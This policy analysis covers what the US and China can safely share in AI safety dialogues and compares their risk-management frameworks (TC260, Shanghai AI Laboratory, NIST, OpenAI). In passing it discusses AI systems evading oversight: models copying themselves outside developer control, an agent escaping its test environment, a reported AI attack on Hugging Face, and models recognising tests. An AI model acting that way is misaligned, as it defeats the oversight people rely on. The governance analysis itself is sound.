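Before a meeting in any channel, someone has to review the agenda and papers and decide what the other side may see. Papers that could both help and hurt are hard to judge. A description of how to test a model for hacking skill, for example, could help a Chinese institute catch a dangerous model before release, but it could also help a military laboratory train one. Chinese officials have the same worry about American readers.

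### Four risks and four research areas

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) offers a method for judging such cases, based on four ways that working with a rival on AI safety could backfire. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose sensitive information from outside AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study to estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

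They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification mechanisms are ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives chances for harm |
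|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification is also relatively safe because the parties can agree in advance which claims to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification still carries some risk, since an inspector in a data center may notice how its owners protect it.

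Evaluations are riskier to share because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's strongest performance can also improve the model. The instruction to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone who wants a model with that skill to measure their progress. Sharing infrastructure is risky because computers bought for safety research can train any model. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, is much less risky to share.

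Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on judgment, not measurement, and they don't advise against work on infrastructure or evaluations. They chose not to assess the benefits, which is a serious gap for an organizer. Protocols look safest because they contain little new information, so a ranking by risk alone favors exchanges from which participants learn little. The ratings also cover whole areas, while an organizer has to decide about individual items. A library of attack prompts could do harm, but it falls under "evaluations" along with a harmless form for reporting test results.

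*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes spreading know-how from revealing how capable one's own systems are, which a government may want to hide even when the know-how is harmless. It also distinguishes tests for offensive skills, such as designing a bioweapon, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Sharing an offensive test can reveal part of how to perform the skill. Evasive tests are the better subject for an exchange, because it is hard to see how a rival could target a particular country with an AI system that escapes all human oversight. Sharing them still carries some risk, because methods for getting a model to act independently are useful to anyone who builds AI agents.

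### What competitors have reason to share

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda from two international conferences in Singapore. The 2025 edition compared AI developers to aircraft manufacturers, which compete for customers but work together on safety standards. Casper and Mindermann (2026) keep this idea in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They write that research on managing AI's risks is often a mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and that competitors lose little by sharing much of it.

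The 2026 edition gives more specific priorities. For biology, they include screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared filters that keep weapons-relevant text out of training data. For cyber risk, they include shared reporting of serious incidents and tools that speed up software repair. Before releasing an open-weight model, the edition says, developers should test what it can do after someone retrains it to cause harm.

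The list of contributors may be as useful to an organizer as the priorities. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee with Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did two people from CAICT, AIIA's secretariat. All took part as individuals. The list includes the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes but not NIST or CAISI. An organizer can therefore show a Chinese institute that its colleagues supported these priorities, but cannot show CAISI the same.

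The Consensus is weak evidence that sharing is safe. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for the claim of mutual interest, and several people, including Mindermann, worked on both documents. Research can also be a priority without being safe to share. For example, the Consensus prioritizes harder tests of offensive cyber skill, but Bucknall and colleagues consider such evaluations sensitive.

### The case for discussing loss of control

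Shortly before the New York talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that loss of control should be their main subject. It cited this summer's incidents and a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development. It also argued that Beijing has selfish reasons to talk. A rogue AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American company in a hurry. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, though Xi's repeated remarks about human control are consistent with it.

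The report proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a declaration that research on alignment and control belongs in the public domain, and a joint statement by the presidents. The AI passages the governments published in September include the incident channel but no definition of a threat, no promise about research and no mention of slowing down.

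The proposal on alignment research matters most for deciding what to share. Alignment research develops methods for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The Center for American Progress argues that a company gains no lasting advantage by keeping these methods secret, because secrecy makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. It sees a case for publishing some of them even if China does not reciprocate, since Chinese developers could then build them into their open-weight models.

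This goes too far as a general rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want, is a safety technique that also makes models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues, like Guest and Williams, use it to show how safety work can spread capability. Guest and Williams suggest narrower subjects that would spread less of it, such as keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another, discouraging them from seeking power, and detecting abnormal behavior. A promise to publish research on those subjects would be easier to defend.

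Experienced negotiators might start with topics other than loss of control. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics. Weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk rated highest on feasibility and value combined. Kimmel found the participants mainly through personal contacts, so the poll can't settle much. The results still point to a problem, because biology ranks high among the subjects worth discussing but its details are some of the most dangerous to share.

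### What American law allows

American export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese engineer can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. Much ordinary safety material needs no license, but some does, depending on the technology, the recipient and the use.

The clearest exemption is for published information. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, such as on the internet or at an open conference. It also covers manuscripts and datasets that their authors send to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them. The easiest way to share a document is therefore to post it online first. People at a closed meeting can discuss anything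 already posted, but speaking there does not count as publishing, so the exemption does not cover unpublished details that an engineer adds when answering a question.

Under the rule, the owners of a test set that contains controlled technology may send it to a Chinese colleague if they intend to publish it. If it is too dangerous to publish, they need another exemption or a license. The law therefore makes publishing a test set easier than sharing it confidentially with a few people, even though confidential sharing is often safer.

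Joint research has a similar limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) exempts the results of fundamental research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them, but it does not exempt controlled technology that one side supplies for the research. Two institutes could publish a joint study freely and still need a license to share a tool they used in it.

Standards work has its own exemption from export controls, which the Commerce Department widened because its 2019 decision to put Huawei on the Entity List had backfired. In the Federal Register (2024), the department explained that American companies had since stopped sharing information in standards bodies where other listed organizations took part, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, the companies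 worried that an unpublished technical conversation might break the law because of who else was taking part.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* now exempts technology shared for standards work from the bureau's export controls on two conditions. The technology must be lightly controlled, apart from a few listed exceptions for encryption and spacecraft, and the standard must be public or meant for publication. NIST and TC260 staff who drafted a public glossary of test terms together could probably rely on this exemption. It would not cover the same people privately exchanging methods for testing hacking skill without planning a standard.

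The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to listed organizations but does not forbid talking to them. An American could discuss published papers with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list, but should get legal advice before giving it an unpublished test set. A 2025 rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more, but Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that Commerce suspended it until November 9, 2026. Anyone inviting a subsidiary of a listed organization should check whether the rule is back in force. The Treasury's sanctions list is stricter, since Americans generally need permission for any dealings with the people and organizations on it. An organizer should check that list before paying for a guest's flight.

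The least clear question is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count if nobody transferred the software. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it took the opposite view of the Mythos and Fable models and applied the controls to foreigners everywhere, including the company's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that a bill in Congress would grant a power that Commerce seems to have assumed it already had. The government soon lifted those controls, but a company should still get a lawyer's opinion before letting a Chinese visitor query an unreleased model.

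### What Chinese law allows

Chinese participants face rules that are broader and often vaguer. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense. It also protects "work secrets", meaning internal official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. A researcher at a state institute may not know whether an unpublished result falls into either category. Sending questions weeks before a meeting helps by giving the Chinese side time to clear its answers. Chinese authors may need their institute's approval even for a draft. A Chinese participant who doesn't answer an American's technical question is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

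China's data rules apply to test sets. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, and the CAC must carry out a security assessment before such data leaves the country. Rules from 2024 made it easier to send data abroad. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains no personal information or important data, and organizations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them or announced that it is. A set of exam questions written from textbooks should be fairly easy to send abroad, but this might be impossible for a set built from hospital records or a power company's logs.

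### Sorting six items

An organizer should look for the least revealing form of an item that is still useful. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States did this in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

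Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are preparing a two-day meeting on unclassified testing, and their staff suggest six items. These might be sorted as follows.

| Item | Gain | Danger | Least revealing useful form | Fitting channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk glossary | Both sides know what the other means | Very low; mostly political wrangling | Full public text with examples | Unofficial dialogue, then standards bodies |
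| Evaluation protocol | Comparable results | Testers' tricks can improve a model | Steps, level of access and scoring for evasive skills, without prompts or training recipes | Agency experts |
| Hazardous biology test set | A check on whether models help to make weapons | Questions and answers can teach; a leak spoils the test | Broad topics, size and grading method, without questions | Agency experts, after security review |
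| Aggregate safeguard result | Evidence about which protections work | Can reveal weak spots or a model's abilities | Success rate with the number and type of attempts | Industry bodies |
| Software flaw | Repair before criminals find it | The recipient may exploit it first | Private report to the maker, public notice after repair | The software's maker |
| Model weights | Independent testing | Hands over the whole model for good | For closed models, none; for open-weight models, the exact version | For closed models, none; for open-weight models, public download |

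A glossary needs to cover terms that the two governments may understand differently. Kimmel warns that one may use "secure and controllable" to mean protecting users, while the other means protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. A definition alone won't reveal this difference, so each entry needs examples. The drafters could ask whether it counts as loss of control if an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and its developer shuts it down an hour later. This would help the two sides discover any disagreement before an incident.

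The biology test set should not be shared. Instead, the two institutes could each run their own private test set on the same open-weight model and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Secure computing environments might one day let one side test a model on the other's questions without seeing them. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations, but these are weak grounds for trusting a rival with weapons-related material. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more technical experts in unofficial talks and a larger role for US national laboratories. Such specialists would help in the security review because they can recognize dangerous details that look harmless.

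The usefulness and risk of sharing the safeguard result depend on how much detail the company includes. "Our filter works well" is useless to another developer. From "Our filter stopped 4,900 of 5,000 attempts by trained testers with ten hours each", that developer can learn what level of protection is achievable. A list of the 100 successful attempts would show attackers how to get past the filter. Even sharing only the figures carries some risk, because criminals would learn that about one skilled attempt in fifty succeeds, so the company may want to strengthen the filter first.

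The software flaw is the only item that it would be a mistake to send to the other delegation even if everyone there were honest. Rules China issued in 2021 forbid giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker, and require makers of network products to report flaws to MIIT within two days. An American who sends a flaw to a Chinese company should therefore expect the government to learn of it before it is repaired. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. The meeting could still discuss how to handle the growing number of flaws. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, and one of them was using AI to repair open-source software.

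Nobody is likely to share the weights of a closed model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a January 2025 rule would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. The two sides could still work on general standards for protecting weights from theft, as long as neither described its own defenses.

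### Sharing too much and too little

People can reveal sensitive information without handing over a secret file, and Guest and Williams give several examples. If a company mentions that it has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models are close to posing it. If a delegation talks mostly about AI cyberattacks, the other side may suspect that the delegation has seen a new cyber capability. Even if wrong, either guess could push the rival to race harder. Participants may also reveal things deliberately, hoping to build trust.

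Items that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive information together, so sorting them one at a time is not enough. For example, a protocol for testing a skill that makes sense only for very capable models, a safeguard result for the same skill and the name of the company that supplied both would together suggest what that company's unreleased model can do. Each delegation needs one person to read the whole package before it goes out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends written rules on what is out of scope, who may see each item and how they may use it. Neither country can enforce the rules on how the other uses what it receives.

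An exchange can also be so cautious that it achieves nothing. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* argues that talks about principles provide a foundation but cannot address AI risks without discussion of specific dangers. Officials could agree that AI should be safe without changing how they test it. The opposite risk is sharing too much. Helen Toner of Georgetown University proposes that the United States show China what it learned when an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the Center for American Progress adopts her proposal. Chinese testers would learn little from a briefing that left out how the system escaped, but describing a weakness that other developers hadn't yet repaired would put those developers in danger. A useful briefing would explain which warning signs the company missed and what it changed afterwards.

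Before approving an item for sharing, each side could write down one decision that the item might change. After comparing protocols, for example, the Shanghai laboratory might give its testers more attempts, or CAISI might add a check for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A first meeting may be worth holding for the introductions alone, but if nobody can name such a decision by the third, the reviewers are probably withholding too much.

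## Comparing the two countries' risk-management documents

Comparing published risk-management documents is the easiest exchange to arrange, because delegations need no clearance to discuss public documents. It can also prevent a later meeting from failing over what "AI safety" means. American testers might arrive to discuss AI models' hacking skill while their Chinese counterparts have prepared a paper on unlawful content.

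China's official texts differ from American company practice on most details that matter for frontier risks. The closest Chinese match to the American approach comes from three organizations that are not regulators: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the developer Z.ai, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

### What 44 documents had in common in 2024

The most systematic comparison so far is by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, 430 in all. They used categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI policy at Georgetown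 University. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each category and discussed the cases where their judgments differed.

An overlap counted as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if the material showed some agreement but also clear differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
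|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults) |
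| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries' documents agreed most on fairly uncontroversial subjects. They agreed only partly on dangerous capabilities, because the two sides often asked different questions. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offers. CAICT, AIIA's secretariat, tested whether models produced text about hazardous chemicals, and classed this under "content security" along with gambling and pornography. American documents also covered persuasion, and models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, in much more depth.

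The sample had 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones, but who wrote them may matter more than how many there were. American executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, whereas companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so some of the overlap is between the US government and Chinese companies. On robustness, for instance, the study compares a NIST definition with white papers from Alibaba and an industry testing center. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not formally measure whether different readers would code the same passage the same way, so an outsider cannot tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

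The documents are also dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework five months after the researchers finished collecting documents. Bias, a moderate overlap in 2024, is now one of the harder subjects to raise with American officials. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The study is still a good checklist of topics, but an organizer should repeat the comparison on current texts before using the study's ratings to choose an agenda.

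### TC260's framework

TC260 said its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration and version 2.0, from September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy a model should check outside tools for security flaws.

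In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Its drafters worry that terrorists could learn from AI systems how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and they want developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To guard against loss of control, they propose that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also acknowledge that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones. Their only remedy is closer assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which does not address criminals who retrain a model that had no flaw. Sheehan and Singer call this remedy unsatisfying.

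China's framework differs more from American practice in how it grades risks than in which risks it lists. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes five risk levels. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. American developers set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, so a highly capable model that only a few researchers use could rank lower in the Chinese system than an American tester would expect.

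Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience rather than for foreign readers. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's national cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to standards for labeling AI-generated content. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to what Chinese standards writers will do next.

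TC260 issued version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, and the change is easy to miss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists version 3.0 in its bibliography but calls it 2.0 in the text, where it cites the advice that open-source developers and communities should disclose risks to users and specify prohibited uses. Anyone who quotes version 2.0 at a meeting should first check the passage against the newer text.

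### Content control

The two countries' documents differ most plainly on content control. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the generative AI standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks in a model's training data or output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover business violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No entry names cyberattacks or weapons, although officials could place instructions for making a weapon under a broad entry such as endangering national security.

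The test procedure reflects these priorities. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 kinds of political and discriminatory content, or at least 850 in total. They must also reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" (违法不良, *weifa buliang*). A provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question, because a separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

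An American tester would recognize most of these methods, such as random sampling, fixed question banks and retesting after an update. The 90 percent pass mark may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate text, but a model that gave one usable weapon recipe in ten attempts would be a disaster. Tests for severe risks have to find the most dangerous thing a model can do, which an average over many answers can hide.

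Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and do not expect that to change. The First Amendment would prevent the US government from imposing most of the political list. An exchange on frontier risks can leave these categories out, but its organizers should say so in the agenda. A joint paper should cite individual clauses of the standard, because citing the whole standard as a model of AI safety would appear to endorse the political list.

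China's binding rules may soon cover more than content. According to the Chinese trade digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the Standardization Administration approved a project in July 2026 for a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of AI agents. The digest calls the project the first of its kind in the world, but it does not yet bind anyone.

### The yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, and a second version followed a year later. It is the Chinese text closest to an American company's safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains its two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it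 can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

The resemblance to American policies reflects shared sources. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the idea behind the laboratory's safety work, describes the yellow line as complementing and extending policies such as Anthropic's. OpenAI says that its approach draws on the same family of policies, which the American testing organization METR first proposed. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that experts in the two countries reached the same conclusions independently, though the shared sources make the documents easier to compare.

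The laboratory's researchers also applied the first version of its framework to seven areas of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment of five, including cyber offense, under the same title.

Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion document for open-weight models in November 2026. Tse and colleagues keep the yellow and red lines but argue that they should apply sooner to open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. They sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release in the red zone. They do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence of such an effect.

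### NIST's guidance and OpenAI's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American text and the least specific about severe risks. Its four functions are assigning responsibility (govern), working out where a system could cause harm (map), testing and tracking the risks (measure) and deciding what to do about them (manage). The framework sets no red lines of the kind a Chinese reader might look for. NIST advises stopping development or deployment when risks are unacceptable, but leaves each organization to decide which risks those are.

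NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, is closer to the Shanghai framework. CAISI published the second draft in January 2025, before it was renamed. The draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, control it before deployment and respond to misuse afterwards. It has separate advice on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It mostly doesn't cover loss of control because it is about deliberate misuse by people.

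Only the companies' documents set actual thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The figures follow California's frontier AI law, which also counts serious injuries. Because testers cannot measure future deaths, OpenAI also describes tiers of ability that they can look for. In biology, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

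OpenAI wrote the framework to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it is less voluntary than an outsider might assume. The company also keeps an older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. American participants should therefore tell their Chinese counterparts which document they mean and whether a law backs it, just as they would want to be told about TC260's "recommended" standards.

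The next table compares the two countries' texts stage by stage. The TC260 column combines version 2.0 of the framework with the generative AI standard.

| Stage | TC260 | Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and Z.ai | NIST | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Nearly 30 risks in the framework, including weapons and loss of control; 31 content risks in the standard | Cyber offense, biological and chemical harm, mass persuasion, loss of control | Left to each organization; the misuse draft deals with deliberate harm | Cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
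| Setting a threshold | Five general risk levels; a 90 percent pass mark for content | Yellow lines as warnings, red lines as limits | No fixed threshold | Tiers of ability, with a definition of severe harm |
| Testing | Question banks and samples of answers | Capability tests; for open weights, tests after deliberate tampering | Methods for measuring risk, without a required test | Automated tests, with expert attacks and outside tests as further evidence |
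| Applying safeguards | Data filtering, refusals, emergency stops | Stronger measures in higher zones; for open weights, mostly before release | A menu of possible measures | Measures matched to the model's ability and how people get access |
| Deciding on release | Content assessment before the official filing | Publish, restrict or suspend, according to zone | The organization decides | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
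| Monitoring | Checks on inputs and outputs, public complaints | Indirect signs, such as altered copies on public websites | A plan for feedback, incidents and shutdown | Automated detection, human review and an incident plan |

The NIST and TC260 documents have little in common on thresholds, although the two bodies would seem to be natural partners. NIST sets no figure, and TC260's most precise figure is about content. Of the documents compared, only those from OpenAI and the Shanghai group have usable frontier thresholds. A comparison of thresholds therefore needs to include developers and laboratories, even if the standards bodies host it.

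The columns can also hide differences in the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open-weight model with the tools and models already available at its release. If every model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each could pass this test while the total danger grew, so Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review the cumulative trend. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to apply as fewer people remember how to work with 2021 tools.

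### Words that do not match

The most troublesome word is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. The generative AI standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements". Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the full text, chose "safety" in most places because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. It used "security" for the separation of training systems from those that serve users. An English reader may therefore see a change of subject where the Chinese text uses the same word throughout.

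The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". This ambiguity can help diplomats, since Washington now avoids "safety" and prefers "security", but it causes problems for testers. A requirement that "the developer shall ensure the model's *anquan*" could mean protecting the model from theft, preventing it from helping hackers, or preventing it from insulting customers. Drafters can keep the Chinese characters next to the English and specify what needs protection and from what.

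Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security center, CISS. The glossary derives two meanings from ordinary usage: the system no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it. The first could cover a badly malfunctioning chatbot. OpenAI's definition is closer to the second, since it covers cases where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But it also includes autonomous acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, such as theft or extortion.

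TC260's framework uses "loss of control" in a third sense. Its official English text, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons. This means dangerous knowledge reaching terrorists, which can happen even when the AI system is working properly. Someone who only counted uses of "loss of control" in the two countries' documents would therefore wrongly conclude that they agree.

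The meaning of "red line" varies just as much. In the Shanghai framework, it marks an unacceptable outcome from a frontier model. CAICT renamed the content security category of its safety benchmark "bottom lines/red lines". The scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue used the term for things that no AI system should do. The word 境外 (*jingwai*), which CSET translates as "foreign", poses a less technical problem. It covers everywhere outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and an American agency may not want to sign a joint text that calls Taiwan's data either foreign or domestic. The phrase "data from outside mainland China" avoids that choice.

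### Cyberattack in two documents

Cyberattacks are a good test case for a comparison because both countries have documents on them and recent experience of them. OpenAI's framework is the obvious American document to use. The Chinese counterpart is the open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, which also addresses whether a developer should release a model.

OpenAI has three tiers of cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives an attacker roughly what is publicly available, or some practical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model with software tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

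Both documents treat a test result as a minimum. OpenAI assumes that users may later get more out of a model than its testers did, and counts a model as over a threshold if it cannot rule that out. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary prompting shows only the lower bound of what an attacker could achieve. They want developers to tamper with the model themselves, for instance by training it for harmful tasks, and then test it again. As an example, they cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers adapted an open-weight model for cyber and biological misuse and compared it with other models. The Chinese framework therefore already recommends an American company's published method, so testers from both countries could begin with it.

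Other passages use similar terms or categories but differ in meaning. OpenAI's three tiers rank a model's ability, while the green, yellow and red zones rank the risk of releasing it. OpenAI could release a Tier 2 model if its safeguards were strong enough, but a model with the same ability might fall in the red zone if its weights were going public and users could easily remove its protections. Both documents also mention lowering barriers for malicious actors. OpenAI means that attacks become easier for people who could not have managed them before. Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes money and skill, though such a group could publish an unsafe version for everyone else.

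Monitoring also seems similar in the two documents but works differently. OpenAI can watch how people use its own service and close accounts, while monitoring under the open-weight framework has to rely on indirect evidence, such as altered copies on hosting sites and patterns of abuse on comparable commercial services.

Two items appear in only one of the documents. Tse and colleagues set no figure for deaths or damage comparable to OpenAI's, and OpenAI's tiers do not account for what Tse and colleagues call "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Under the resilience criterion, the same model could be acceptable in a country whose hospitals and power companies repair software quickly and unacceptable in one where they do not. This makes sense for a national regulator but is hard to apply to open-weight models, which reach every country at once. The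 developer would have to plan for the least prepared country, and the framework includes no method for doing so.

The official Chinese standard has "cybersecurity" in its title but helps little with offensive cyber risk. It requires providers to look for backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs, which both concern attacks on the model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260's requirements of February 2024 mentioned AI writing malware, so Chinese standards writers have considered the danger. A second comparison could pair the cyber section of the Shanghai framework with the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which addresses what safeguards are sufficient against offensive cyber risk.

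Comparing the documents passage by passage will not catch every misunderstanding. The two sides could instead classify the same hypothetical model. For example, the model might be able to complete an attack on an ordinary company's network but not on a well-protected bank's, and users might be able to remove its refusals in an afternoon. Each side would write down the tier or zone it would assign, the safeguards it would require and whether it would release the model. The two sides would learn more from the answers than from comparing definitions again, and neither would have to discuss a real product.

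### What developers should do before release

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments use their official dialogue to discuss testing for capabilities that threaten national security. They think the governments could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and which thresholds are critical. The dialogue would then turn to what developers owe the public before they release a model. The proposal predates the 2026 dialogue, but it fits Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods.

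Every text in the comparison covers the period before a model's release, where practice in the two countries has begun to converge slightly. Tse and colleagues report that in August 2026 Z.ai, citing the risk of misuse, let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under Trump's June order, American developers may likewise give the government and trusted partners early access to a powerful model. The main difference is who gets access first, since Z.ai chose its own partners.

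The proposal has political problems on both sides. The Trump administration may refuse to discuss "duties", though it might accept "recommended practices". Chinese developers publish more of their best models as open weights, so strict release rules would burden them more than their American rivals. Chinese participants could reasonably suspect an attempt to slow them down. It would help if the American side accepted equally specific practices for closed models, such as limits on who may use them and deadlines for responding to abuse.

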